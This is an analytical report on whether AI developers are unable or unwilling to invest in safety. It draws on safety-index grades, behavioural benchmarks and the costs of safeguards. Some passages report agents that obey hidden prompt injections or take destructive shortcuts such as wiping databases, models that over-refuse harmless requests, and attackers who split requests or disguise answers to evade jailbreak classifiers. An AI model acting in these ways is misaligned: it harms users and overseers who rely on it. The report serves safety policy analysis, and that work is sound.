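# Whether AI developers are able and willing to invest in safety, and what differences between them imply for regulation

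## What does it mean for a developer to be unable, or unwilling, to make its models safe?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the United States; Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a think tank's twice-yearly assessment, covers all of them except Moonshot. The companies differ widely in their models' rankings and in their finances. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's digest of a leaderboard on which users vote between anonymous answers, put Google's models in the first three places for the week to 22 November 2026, Meta's best in fourth and Anthropic's in seventh. The highest Chinese entry, from Moonshot, came 22nd. Epoch AI's *Leading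 AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, while China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

A developer's safety design consists of the training, testing, safeguards, security and release rules it uses to keep its model from causing harm. Training shapes how the model tends to behave. Researchers at Anthropic have proposed rewinding the later stages of training and trying again whenever signs of misbehaviour appear. Developers test for those signs, and under the same proposal auditors would examine the model at several points during training, partly by studying its internal workings. Safeguards apply while people are using the model. A filter might block a request for help with a cyberattack, for instance. Security keeps intruders from stealing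 or altering the model and other sensitive data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists such theft and tampering, along with misuse for cyberattacks, among the things developers already have to prevent. Release rules set out in advance the conditions a model must meet before the public can use it. A developer may decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen will not be released until its safeguards work.

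Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own precautions are sufficient. A company that wants to spend little on safety can therefore promise little, and have low safety without breaking a promise.

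A developer that does less for safety than another may lack ability or willingness. Ability is the level of safety it could reach with its money, staff, computing power and the knowledge available. Willingness is the level it would choose, given that more safety can mean spending more money, accepting delays or having a model that performs worse. Conditional willingness is a readiness to do more for safety only if rivals do the same. The binding constraint is whichever factor limits safety now, so relaxing it makes models safer, while relaxing another factor has no effect.

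There are economic reasons to suspect that developers are not willing to invest enough in safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI would fall on third parties, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent them, and that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". A company with weak incentives can also lack the engineers it needs to make its models safe.

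### Three invented developers

The simplest way to combine the two factors is to say that a developer's safety equals the lower of its ability and its willingness:

safety = min(ability, willingness)

Suppose safety is measured on a scale where 10 is the level the risk requires. Developer A is able to reach 8 but willing to pay only for 3, while Developer B is willing to pay for 8 but able to reach only 3. Both end up at 3, so someone who examined only the finished models could not tell the two companies apart.

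They respond very differently to help and to pressure, though. If both borrow engineers and tools worth three more points of ability, B rises to 6 and A stays where it was. If they instead face a fine so large that each would rather pay for 8, A rises to 8, but B stays at 3 and has to pay the fine from a budget that was already too small for its safety work.

Developer C can reach a safety level of 8. It will pay for 8 if its rivals match it, and for 4 if they do not. In a market with A and B, which are both at 3, C settles at 4, and more engineers would not raise its level. If every company in the market resembled C, there would be two stable outcomes. Either all of them stay at 4, each waiting for the rest, or all of them stay at 8 and none wants to change. The companies have the same means and preferences in both cases, so the four-point difference comes entirely from what each expects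 the others to do.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the classic case in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), which starts from a magazine report on professional ice hockey after a hockey stick injured a player's brain. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Many players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, which makes their position a little harder than C's. C keeps to 8 once its rivals are there, but a player who thinks helmets slow him down may be tempted to take his off even when everyone else is wearing one. He needs the league's rule to restrain him as well as to reassure him that the others will wear theirs.

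Schelling also points out that people can adjust to one another only if they can see what the others have chosen. Anybody can see which cars have snow tyres, but not which carry a tow chain in the boot. Much of safety design is similarly hidden. C cannot match a rival's internal testing or security if it cannot check them, so it may stay at 4 even though a competitor has quietly gone to 8. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that independent experts with access to non-public information verify developers' claims. The paper's aim is public confidence in the technology, but C could also use such audits to learn when its condition holds.

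The safety gap is the difference between one developer and another. In the example, A and B are at 3 and C is at 4, so the gap is one point. The safety shortfall is the difference between what the best developer does and what the risk requires, here 10 minus 4, or six points. If A and B rose to C's level, the gap would close but the shortfall would still be six points. Even if every developer were fully willing to invest in safety, a two-point shortfall would remain, because neither A nor C knows how to get beyond 8 and doing so requires discoveries that nobody has made. Real assessors report both a gap and a shortfall. Anthropic came first in the summer 2026 index, but no company earned more than a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

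### Where the model breaks down

A developer's ability and willingness to make its models safe are linked, though the formula treats them as independent. One link is the safety tax, which is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer model compared with an equally capable, less safe one. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. People can get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate, or researchers can reduce it.

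Lowering the price of safety can change what a reluctant developer does. Suppose A budgets three units of money for safety and each point costs one unit. If new methods halve the price, the same budget buys 6 points instead of 3, even though A is no more public-spirited. The simple model missed this because it assumed that better know-how would make no difference to A. The formula should be min(ability, budget ÷ price), and research affects both terms. A might, however, keep the savings and stay at 3 points, which would show that it was aiming for a level of safety rather than spending a fixed budget. This is a reason to watch what developers do when a safety method becomes cheap.

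Unwillingness can also lead to inability over time. A developer that declined for years to hire safety staff or build testing tools will not have them when it changes its mind. An outsider will then see a willing company with little ability, just like B, although its earlier choices caused this. Money may not fix the problem quickly, because the company has to find experienced people, who then have to learn its systems.

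*Ten people on the inside*, an essay by a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood, describes a hypothetical developer that is both incompetent at putting safety measures in place and unwilling to put much effort into them. Ten worried employees there, with perhaps 3% of the company's computing power, can introduce only measures that need few resources and inconvenience nobody else. The researcher thinks they could still reduce the risk substantially. Readers who replied were less hopeful. One thought the share of computing power would probably be closer to 0.3%, and objected that hardly any useful measure leaves everyone else's work undisturbed. If that objection is right, skilled safety staff can add little until their colleagues accept some inconvenience, and the number of safety researchers at a developer is a weaker measure of its ability to make its models safe than it seems.

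### Why firms break rules

Scholars of regulation studied the same question in factories, nursing homes and farms long before AI. Kagan and Scholz (1984), whose work Corneliussen reviews in *Justifying Non-Compliance* (2004), distinguished firms that calculate, firms that disagree and firms that are incompetent. A calculating firm obeys a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the cost of obeying. Ford's executives calculated in this way when they weighed the cost of redesigning a car against a figure for the deaths the redesign would prevent, and kept the car in production. A dissenting firm normally respects the law but breaks rules it considers arbitrary or unreasonable. An incompetent firm tries to comply but fails, for example because its managers misread the rule or don't know that their subordinates take short cuts. Kagan and Scholz warned that enforcement designed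 for one type of firm does harm when applied to another.

Calculation corresponds to unwillingness and incompetence to inability, but dissent doesn't fit either word exactly. A developer that believes a risk isn't real will not pay to prevent it, so its willingness in the formula is low, yet evidence might persuade it to act when a fine would not. Incompetence also covers more than a lack of resources, since a rich company can lose track of its own promises.

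In 1982, Eugene Bardach and Kagan guessed that calculating "bad apples" made up about a fifth of regulated firms, and thought even that figure too high. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, estimated that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would comply conditionally, as long as the authorities caught and punished the 5%. *Building Better Compliance*, an article in the Texas Law Review, doubts that such shares carry over from one industry or period to another. It expects more resistance where firms are under economic stress, where a rule is costly and where breaches are hard to detect. Costly rules and hidden breaches are both plausible in frontier AI, so Bowles's 5% is probably too low for it.

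Inability matters more in statistical studies of compliance than a cynic would expect. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, studied Danish farmers and found that awareness of the rules was critical, that moral and social motives mattered as much as calculation, and that coercion by inspectors could backfire. Brehm and Hamilton (1996), in *Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting*, asked whether Minnesota plants that failed to report toxic releases were ignorant of the duty or evading it. Because they could not observe what managers knew or intended, they tested which traits predicted a violation. Traits associated with ignorance were better predictors than traits associated with evasion, and the violators tended to be small plants that released little.

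Governments break rules both because they are unwilling to comply and because they are unable to. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) analysed more than 6,300 violations of European law by member states. Powerful states, which can most easily defy the rules, broke them most, and small states with efficient bureaucracies broke them least. Britain and Italy had similar political power, but Britain complied much better, which Börzel and her co-authors attribute to its more efficient administration.

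These findings apply only partly to AI. A Danish farmer may never have heard of a rule on manure, but a frontier developer employs lawyers and often wrote the commitment in question itself. The developer therefore probably knows the rule, though it still has a good excuse if it doesn't know how to comply. The studies also concern breaches of law, whereas several leading AI developers adopted their common safety measures voluntarily, so a developer that does less than a rival may not be breaking any rule.

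Even with full access to the files, one case can fit every explanation for breaking the rules. Corneliussen studied a Norwegian biotechnology firm with fewer than ten employees that grew genetically modified bacteria in large tanks. Its licence required it to inactivate the bacteria before discharging waste and to report accidents. The firm admitted to at least eight faulty releases in a year; inspectors later counted close to thirty over about thirteen months. The firm said it had been unsure when to report, which suggests incompetence. Its scientists regarded the treatment as proven and saw no point in waiting for test results each time, which suggests dissent. And because the storage tank was too small, holding the waste until the results came in would have slowed production, which suggests calculation. Corneliussen declined to choose between these explanations.

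### What one would expect to see

A fact helps to choose between explanations only if it is more likely under one than under another. The table lists what to expect, under each explanation, of a developer that does less for safety than it could.

| Where to look | Unable | Unwilling | Willing only if rivals are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Safety rises with resources; the poorest do least | Rich developers trail poorer ones | Close rivals do about the same, whatever their resources |
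| Cheap, well-known measures | Present; the costly or difficult ones are missing | Missing too | Present; the missing ones would delay a release |
| Free tools and published methods | The developer adopts them quickly | They lie unused unless they improve the product | The developer adopts those that cost it no time |
| A fine or scandal that hits it alone | Little change, or withdrawal from the market | Prompt improvement | Some improvement, with complaints that rivals escape |
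| A rival adds or drops a safeguard | No change | No change | The developer follows |
| A proposed common rule, binding all competitors | Requests for time, help or exemptions | Opposition, or efforts to weaken it | Support, but no move before the rule arrives |

A dissenting developer would look much like an unwilling one, but it would probably argue publicly that the measure is pointless, as Corneliussen observes that firms that break a rule on principle are usually open about it. It would probably also change course when the evidence of danger changes.

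Some rows are more reliable evidence than others. What a developer says about its own motives is weak evidence, since an unwilling company can easily claim that it lacks the money or blame its rivals. Schelling describes a hockey player, Don Awrey, who said after a team-mate's injury that he would start wearing a helmet and did not care what anybody said. Television viewers in Boston could see that he still played without one. Support for a common rule is also ambiguous, because a rich developer may favour a rule precisely because poorer competitors could not meet it. And when several developers tighten their safeguards within a month of each other, they may all be responding to the same alarming result rather than to one another.

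Comparisons like the one between Britain and Italy are more informative because they hold one factor roughly constant. If two developers had similar money and staff but very different safety, that would suggest the cause is not a lack of resources, though one of them may still be badly organised. It is even more informative to see how developers respond when a single factor changes, such as which of them use a good testing tool once it is released for free.

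## How large is the difference in safety between developers?

The AI Safety Index is the most detailed comparison of frontier developers. For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. It used public documents, press reports, published test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts on machine learning and AI governance graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in six domains, with each expert grading the domains closest to their own field. Each domain grade is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain grades.

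| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
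| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Current harms" combines a model's results on safety tests with matters such as user privacy, past incidents and military work. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

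Anthropic scores 2.33 points higher than Mistral, a difference of more than two letter grades. The largest gap between consecutive companies in the ranking is the 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta, which separates a leading group of three from the other six. If an A (4.0) represents what the risk requires, even Anthropic falls 1.34 points short, which is less than its lead over Mistral. In existential safety, the shortfall is larger than the differences between companies, because grades range only from D+ to F and the two best companies are 2.7 points short of an A.

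The leading three bring in outside testers, pay people who report flaws, and test versions of their models that lack the usual training to refuse, which shows what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Most of the others don't do these things, though Meta does some of them. xAI published no data on whether its model could carry out AI research. The other four companies have no safety framework and gave the reviewers little or nothing to assess. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy for employees who want to report dangers.

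None of the nine companies ran a controlled trial to test whether its best model makes people more capable of causing harm, and almost none had an independent party review its safety tests. OpenAI was the only company to explain when outside testing took place relative to its own staff's use of a new model. It said the testers finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

### How the ranking has moved

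The first edition, in late 2024, covered six companies and used 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* reported that Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. The next table gives the scores from the three editions since then. Its middle column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

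| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

The same three companies have led every edition, but the order below them changes a good deal. Between winter 2025 and summer 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in winter, so those places meant little. Meta climbed two places by gaining 0.22 points.

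Meta is the only company whose result has improved in every edition of the index. Its latest gains came in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, while its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. Part of that fall may be because the index now also counts major incidents and military work under current harms. Still, Meta mainly improved its testing and published policies, and there is no sign in the grades that its products did less damage.

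xAI lost 0.52 points. Its grade for information sharing dropped from C to D and its grade for governance from D to F, and those two changes account for about a third of a point. xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time. The reviewers condemned it for reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale, but xAI already had an F for current harms in the winter, so the letter could not go any lower.

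DeepSeek's record is a reason to be careful about treating changes in score as changes in safety. Its score almost tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half. The company's safety design is unlikely to have changed that much twice in a year. More likely, the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers' reading of it changed, and such changes especially affect the scores of companies that disclose little. xAI's score fell by about as much as DeepSeek's, so the fall on its own is weak evidence that xAI became less safe.

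The gap between the two groups has persisted for as long as the index has existed, without a steady trend in either direction. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the winter edition, described a "clear and growing divide". The distance between third and fourth place had grown since the summer, from 0.53 to 0.91 points, but the four trailing companies that appear in all three editions in the table had gained on the leading three. On average, they were 1.35 points behind in summer 2025, 1.25 points behind in the winter and 1.49 points behind in summer 2026. An individual developer can still leave the bottom of the table, as Meta did by rising from an F to a D+ in under two years, although it is still well short of third place.

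### What the index rewards

Only four of the 37 indicators test how models behave. If the reviewers gave equal weight to the nine indicators in the current-harms domain, those four would make up about 7% of the overall score. Most of the rest concern what a company has promised, organised or disclosed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it can't verify their claims, and that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It left out spending on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because companies rarely publish it. A developer would get no credit for excellent security that it didn't disclose.

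The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only disclosure, ranks the companies in a similar order. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces its 2025 scores, in which Anthropic got 46 points out of 100, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18 and xAI 14. This could be because the safety index largely measures openness, or because careful companies have more to show and so publish more. The safety index's grades for current harms, the domain that comes closest to measuring results, give some support to the first explanation. Z.ai and Alibaba are only a third of a grade behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind in that domain, but more than a full point behind in the overall score.

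The reviewers assess companies' documents critically, however. They marked Meta down in governance for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, regardless of what its whistleblower policy promised. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause commitments.

Outsiders cannot easily check the seven reviewers' judgement. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, and it keeps the individual grades confidential, so nobody else can tell whether the reviewers agreed. A difference as small as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba means nothing, and the difference of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind could well depend on who was on the panel.

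Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This probably affects how far companies fall short more than the gap between them, because a reviewer who thinks the danger is extreme will give every company a low grade without changing their order. But some indicators favour companies that agree with the institute. One is whether a company's leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk. Another is whether the company has endorsed a call, promoted by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Mistral, whose leaders tend to play down such risks, is likely to lose marks on both.

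Mistral objected, in a statement to Axios, that the index penalises developers who release their model weights. It argued that customers of such a developer can add whatever safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine the model. But anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything, and the institute found no safeguards against this in the models of Mistral, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Open release can't fully explain low grades, because Z.ai publishes the weights of its best model and still finished above xAI, which keeps its best model's weights private.

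eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* suggests using the grades to compare how companies govern themselves, since they don't certify how safely any particular model performs. For that one has to test the models.

### How the models behave

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to 20 models from ten developers in May and June 2025. The mean share of safe answers ranged from 86.2% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R. A program wrote 25 prompts for each of ten written policies, such as a ban on helping with fraud, and each prompt was designed to get a model to break the policy. An AI judge marked the answers safe or unsafe. Contreras threw out 24 prompts on which the judge was inconsistent, and a human rater agreed with the judge on 93% of a sample of the rest.

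The spread of 34 points is weak evidence of a difference between any two models, because each model had only ten domain scores and these varied a great deal. The 20 models differed as a set (p = 0.04), but no pair differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. Scores depended far more on the subject of the prompt than on the model. On average, the models gave safe answers to 95.7% of the prompts about misinformation and 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation. Some of these failures may be disagreements about policy, since a developer may regard an invented speech by a politician as harmless satire while Contreras counts it as a violation. Contreras's company sells the testing tool, so it has an interest in finding that models need more testing, but no obvious interest in which developer comes first.

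Models increasingly act as agents that run commands on a computer, where they can do damage that nobody asked for. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, gave 13 models 716 programming tasks in isolated software projects and then checked what each model had done to the files, data and permissions. There were three kinds of task:

- An attacker had hidden instructions in a project file or in the output of a tool.
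- Nobody was hostile, but there was a risky shortcut, such as resetting an entire database when a small change would do.
- The request was reasonable in itself, but a note somewhere in the project showed that carrying it out there would be unsafe.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did harm in 54.7% of its runs, excluding those in which it failed at the task or refused it needlessly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did harm in 63.9%. Most of the other models, all from Chinese developers, were between 70% and 80%, and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, reached 84.7%. The warning notes did little good, since 82.5% of the runs that included one, across all the models, ended in harm. When Hu and colleagues repeated 100 of the tasks with two other programs controlling the models, the ranking stayed much the same.

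On this test, OpenAI is closer to Z.ai, whose GLM-5 did harm in 71.0% of its runs, than to Anthropic. The difference between developers is also much smaller than even the safest agent's rate of harm. A company would gain something by choosing the safest programming agent, but that agent would still do harm more often than not in situations like these.

Hu and colleagues also ran the same 13 models through nine older tests, and some of these showed very large differences. One test plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads while using its tools. These attacks never succeeded against the Anthropic and OpenAI models, but succeeded 87.2% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2. They succeeded only 2.1% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, which shows that a Chinese developer can do well on this test. In another test, made up of harmless requests, some of which sound dangerous,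 Claude Opus 4.6 complied with 32.2%, GPT-5.4 with 53.6% and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 with 68.2%. Part of the apparent safety of the Anthropic and OpenAI models therefore comes from refusing requests they should have fulfilled, which makes them less useful to their users.

Other tests hardly separate the developers. On HELM Safety, a set of five tests of biased and harmful answers, most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and Stanford HAI suspects that the set is no longer fine-grained enough to tell them apart. Deliberate attacks might separate the models better. In an early version of a test by the industry consortium MLCommons, nearly every model's safety score dropped when users tried to trick it. But the consortium identified the models only by number, so we can't use its results to compare developers.

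### Why one score is not enough

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) review 373 studies of how researchers test language models and argue that capability, behaviour and governance should each have their own score. Their main reason is that a score is only a stand-in for the property people care about, so it can rise while the property stays the same once developers train or select models to do well on the test. A combined score makes this harder to notice, because a gain in one part can hide a loss in another. For example, Meta rose in the safety index with better grades for policies but a worse one for harms, which its total alone would not show.

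Measures of governance and measures of model behaviour also measure different things. An auditor with access to a company's records can check its claims about a model, but that access doesn't make the model harder to misuse. And outsiders can't observe all developers equally well. Researchers can run attacks on a model with open weights that are impossible on one they reach only through the company's servers, so the open model may have more known failures just because researchers had more opportunity to find them. Closed developers may publish internal test results that nobody else could produce.

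The choice of measure can reverse the order of two developers, as an illustrative exercise by Ulurmak and Kurban shows. They used public evidence to score ten models from 0 to 1 on several measures. Capability scores varied little, from 0.86 to 0.92. Scores for resistance to an attacker who gets 100 attempts ranged from 0.15 to 0.52, with Meta's Llama 4 (0.52) and Mistral Large 3 (0.48) above Claude Opus 4.5 (0.37). On governance, Claude scored 0.835 and Mistral 0.33. These scores don't establish that Mistral's model is harder to break than Anthropic's, because the underlying tests differed and Ulurmak and Kurban list the 100-attempt figures for both Llama and Mistral as estimates. They also warn that the exercise is not a ranking.

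### Do the measures rank developers alike?

The table shows the safety index alongside results from the two behavioural tests. The Contreras results are for each developer's best-scoring model, and the SABER results are for its newest model (for Alibaba, the largest model in its newest family).

| Developer | Safety index, summer 2026 (higher is safer) | Contreras, 2025: safe answers (higher is safer) | SABER, 2026: runs with harm (lower is safer) |
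|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 86.2% | 54.7% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 85.5% | 63.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 78.5% | – |
| Meta | 1.32 | 67.4% | – |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | 71.0% |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 73.4% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 68.7% | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 64.9% | 79.6% |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 70.3% | – |

The rankings agree more closely than criticisms of the index would suggest. SABER ranks the five developers it shares with the index in the same order. Contreras's tests, run shortly before the index's summer 2025 edition, also match that edition's order for the six developers they share: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek. These matches would be unlikely if the index measured only paperwork. But they depend on only a few companies and on small differences. Replacing DeepSeek's V3.2 with its older V3 model in the SABER column would move DeepSeek ahead of Alibaba.

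Mistral is the clear exception, last in the index but fourth among these developers in Contreras's test. This may be because its models behave tolerably even though the company lacks a safety framework and the other things that reviewers look for. If so, European law, the strictest among the three regions, has had little effect on its paperwork. But Contreras tested versions of Mistral's models from early 2024, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the company's current model does poorly on safety benchmarks too. The two rankings may therefore differ partly because Contreras tested older models.

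There is much less agreement about the size of the gap. Recent models score almost the same on HELM Safety, grades in the index differ by more than two letters, and the gaps in older tests of agents range from a few percentage points to nearly ninety. The scales aren't comparable, and no one has established how much less harm a higher score on any of them means in practice.

The index applies the same standards to every company without accounting for how capable its models are, but a weak model with poor safeguards may be less dangerous than a strong one with good safeguards. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026, and stayed in the index because of its continuing investment. Anthropic, which ranked first in every edition, had by then built Mythos, a system that found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and wrote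 working attacks for them. Despite its better grade, Anthropic could be further than DeepSeek from having the safeguards its own models need.

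## What does safety work cost, and can the trailing developers afford it?

Frontier developers don't publish safety budgets, so outsiders estimate them, mainly from the number of people who work on safety and the topics a company publishes on. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) newspaper column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counts roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. At a generous $1 million each, they would cost about $373 million a year. Anthropic alone spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, as reported in Herrera and Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

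The headcount is rough. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety role", although alignment research, attack testing, moderation and policy are different jobs. The average also obscures very large differences between developers. xAI's safety team reportedly has two or three people, while OpenAI's has about 200.

Reorganisations make such headcounts even harder to interpret. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026, when its head of safety left. In February, OpenAI had dissolved its Mission Alignment group and moved the six members to research and product teams, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on safety teams at American developers. After a move like that, the safety headcount may fall even though the same people are doing the same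 work, or stay the same even though they now work on products.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counts publications instead: 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model sorted them by title into safety, capabilities and other work. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic, despite its reputation for safety. But the count leaves out a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, and it gives a short post the same weight as a year's project. Safety also probably makes up a larger share of what developers publish than of what they do, because they keep most of their capabilities work secret.

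The $9.7 billion in Anthropic's prospectus is a firmer number, but it covers all research computing and doesn't show how much went to safety. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, it said the money would advance its safety and interpretability research, expand its computing and scale its products, but didn't say how much would go to each (Anthropic, 2026).

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

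In July 2023 OpenAI made one of the few safety promises that include a number, saying it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people, but OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. 苗 recounts that Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said OpenAI had neglected safety and given its computing and other resources to product teams. That same month the journalist Jeremy Kahn, drawing on about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving its 20%. In August a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized".

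Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing it set aside would soon have been a small share of its total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 figure is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of what OpenAI had by the end of 2025. The promise was larger than this if OpenAI counted machines it had ordered but not yet received, as it may have, but the promised share would still have shrunk as OpenAI's total grew seventeenfold.

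Devoting a fifth of current research computing to safety would be a real sacrifice. At Anthropic, it would have cost $1.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That is more than the company's operating income for the same period, which was $1.62 billion after adjusting for non-cash charges, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

### What particular safeguards cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed costs for one safeguard, its classifiers. These are additional AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers, and block exchanges about, for example, biological weapons. They are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless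 requests and used a lot of computing. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. According to NeuronFeed, a news site, this figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The updated version also raised computing costs by 23%, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) acknowledges that these costs limited its practical use.

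Their later system uses less computation and is harder to defeat. Attackers had learned to break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model disguise its answer, so the researchers trained a classifier to judge each answer together with the question. This "exchange classifier" alone needed 50% more computation than the earlier system. They reduced the total by checking in two stages. The first stage is a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it takes a weighted sum of internal numbers the main model already produces as it writes. According to the United Nations University, the probe in the final system flags about 5.5% of exchanges, and only those go to the exchange classifier. The verdict then gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

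Cunningham and colleagues report that the whole system uses one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier alone and refuses one in 2,000 requests in real traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, no attack produced answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. OwnYourAI, a consultancy that reproduces the paper's cost table, puts the final overhead at 3.5% of the previous generation's. If that generation added 23% to the computing bill, the new system adds about 0.8%.

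Testing a model before release can also be cheap. A public test such as SABER, which has 716 programming tasks, costs a few thousand dollars to run if each task uses a few dollars' worth of computing. Human testers cost more. To test the first classifiers, Anthropic invited 183 people, who spent over 3,000 hours on attacks for rewards of up to $15,000, according to NeuronFeed. Paying them all $200 an hour would have cost about $600,000.

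The larger expense is the time that testing takes. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16,956 million, or about $184 million a day. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, each week of delay costs $129 million, around 200 times as much as the testers, and more if customers leave for a rival. A developer can reduce this cost by testing earlier versions while training continues, but it then knows less about the version it releases.

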